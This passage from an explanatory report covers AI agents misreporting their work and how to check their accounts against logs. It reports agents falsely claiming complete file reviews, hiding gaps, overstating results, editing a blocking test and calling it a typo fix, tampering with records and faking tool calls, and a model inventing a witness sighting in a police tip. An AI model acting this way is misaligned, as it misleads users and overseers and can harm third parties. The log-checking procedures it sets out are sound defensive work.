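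The payment sentence is close to an instruction to give a particular number, so the models may simply have been obeying it. The results also depended heavily on its wording. Across five paraphrases, the number of text reports that Qwen2.5-VL 3B shaded ranged from 7 to all 120. All four models were small and open, and the pictures were artificial, so the rates can't be applied to leading models. But the study shows that a model can read a picture correctly and still misreport it, so a fact-finder has good reason to ask what instructions the model received.

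### Agents that claim checks they did not run

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 leading models without offering a reward for false reports. They asked the agents to review collections of files, for example to audit a program's security or vet mathematical proofs, and to explain how they had scoped the review. The researchers then checked the agents' logs to see which files they had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

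In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of those runs, didn't disclose the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in the remaining fifth. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports, counting both false claims and undisclosed gaps, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, 77%, but their reports at least warned the user to look further.

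These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, since Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports of ordinary work from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

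They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and 13% misdescribed something the agent had observed. Two of the agents made mistakes that an honest person could make. One kept only the summary line of a code checker's output, which gave the number of files checked and stated that the checker had changed nothing. The agent reported "All clean", but the line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. The other agent described a new version of a website as "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered the old version.

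The direction of the errors is better evidence of a bias than any single case. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted. In all nine, the agent claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. Carelessness alone should also have produced some errors that made the work sound worse than it was.

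### Training agents to admit unfinished work

Training may cause this bias. If a grader sees only the final report, a convincing claim of success can earn a better score than an admission that the agent did not read some files. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar one for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions.

After OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that a task was impossible, GPT-5 invented fewer answers about missing charts than o3 did, but GPT-5.2 did not keep that improvement. The later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports on 94% of the file reviews they left incomplete. One possible reason is that the reviews were tedious but not impossible. Training a model to admit that a file is missing may not teach it to admit that it skipped one. A grader would have to compare the report with the log to reward that kind of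 honesty.

Telling agents to report failure may also help. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. When the prompt included the sentence "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the model reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it declared the task done in 4 of 12 runs, though it disclosed the problem each time. Such an instruction is easy to add, but larger models might respond differently.

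### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described the murder and included a form for tips. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

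Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip from Anthropic's report. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" around the time of the crime, near the street named on the web page it had seen. Anthropic noted that the page contained no description of the killer. The model took the location from the page and invented the sighting.

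The model therefore made up the tip rather than misreading something. Doing so helped it complete its task, because the form asked for a witness's information and the model needed some to submit. Nothing suggests that it was trying to obstruct the investigation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action and describes the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal. The false claim to have been a witness would have been a problem even if the form had been harmless.

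The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If a detective had received it, the wording alone would not have exposed it, because a cautious human witness might write much the same, but asking which description the writer meant might have. Anthropic's log showed where the tip came from, but the company discovered it only on 28 September, when the evidence was 72 days old, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

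### Checking the account against the log

No record exists of everything a human witness saw, so investigators have to rely on traces such as phone data or security footage. An agent receives its evidence through its input, which software can record in full. If a photograph never appears in a complete log, the agent did not look at it. The water company could use this to check its agent's report:

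1. Before the task starts, set the software to record every file the agent opens, every command it runs and everything it receives in return. Store this log where the agent cannot change it.
2. Split the report into separate claims. "I checked all 2,000 gauges and none is above 6 bar" combines a claim about the agent's actions with a claim about the photographs.
3. Ask the agent for the location of each observation, such as the file name and the part of the picture. Check that the agent opened that file before reporting the reading.
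4. After the agent has delivered its report, pick a random sample of readings and have a person compare them with the photographs.

The log must also include the records of any other agents that did part of the work. Some programs store those records separately, and leaving them out could make a true claim look false.

If n randomly chosen readings are all correct, the company can be 95% confident that the share of false readings is below

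$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

That is about 5% for a sample of 60 and 1% for a sample of 300. However, an agent can avoid alarms by misreporting only the high readings. If 20 of the 2,000 gauges are above 6 bar and the agent reports all of them as normal, a sample of 60 has only a 46% chance of including any of them. The company should also have a model read every photograph in a new conversation that doesn't mention alarms, and send staff to check any gauge where the two readings differ.

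Software can help compare longer reports with their logs. Yang and colleagues built a checker that used GPT-6 Astra to look for the kinds of false claim they had found. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its warnings were justified. The same model caught 60% when asked only to find unfaithful claims. Telling a model which kinds of error to look for seems to work better than a general request, as it does with jurors. Staff still need to examine important claims themselves.

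A log alone can't show whether an agent reported its actions honestly. *Truthgate* first judged the model's honesty only from its actions and labelled nine runs as false claims of success, because the model had edited a test that was blocking it. But in all nine runs the model had told the user about the edit, although it described the change as fixing a typo.

### What a log leaves out

A log can show that an agent opened a file, but not that it read the file properly. In 18% of the runs where Smyth and colleagues found that the agent had opened every file, it covered less than half of the text. Similarly, a log can show that the model received a photograph, but not whether it read the dial correctly, so the company still needs the original photograph.

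A log may also record an action without its result. *AgentSWE* found that an entry marked as completed did not prove that the files were in the intended state. If an agent sends a command to close a valve, the log may show that the command went through even though the valve is stuck open. Missing files cause further gaps. Yang and colleagues could not settle 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected, because the records did not establish the state of the work at the time.

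Some agents also tamper with records. Anthropic has described test scenarios in which agents altered records or hid a code change. Smyth and colleagues report that, in an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the evaluator METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A log is reliable only if separate software writes it and the agent cannot access it.

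Even a perfect log does not show why a report is false. If the agent opened a clear photograph of a gauge at 8 bar and reported 5, it may have misread the dial or knowingly reported a lower number. To find out, the company can give the agent the same photographs many times, with and without the instruction to raise few alarms. If the agent reports 5 equally often either way, the instruction probably did not cause the error. If it reports 5 mostly when the instruction is present, the company should remove the instruction and recheck the earlier reports.
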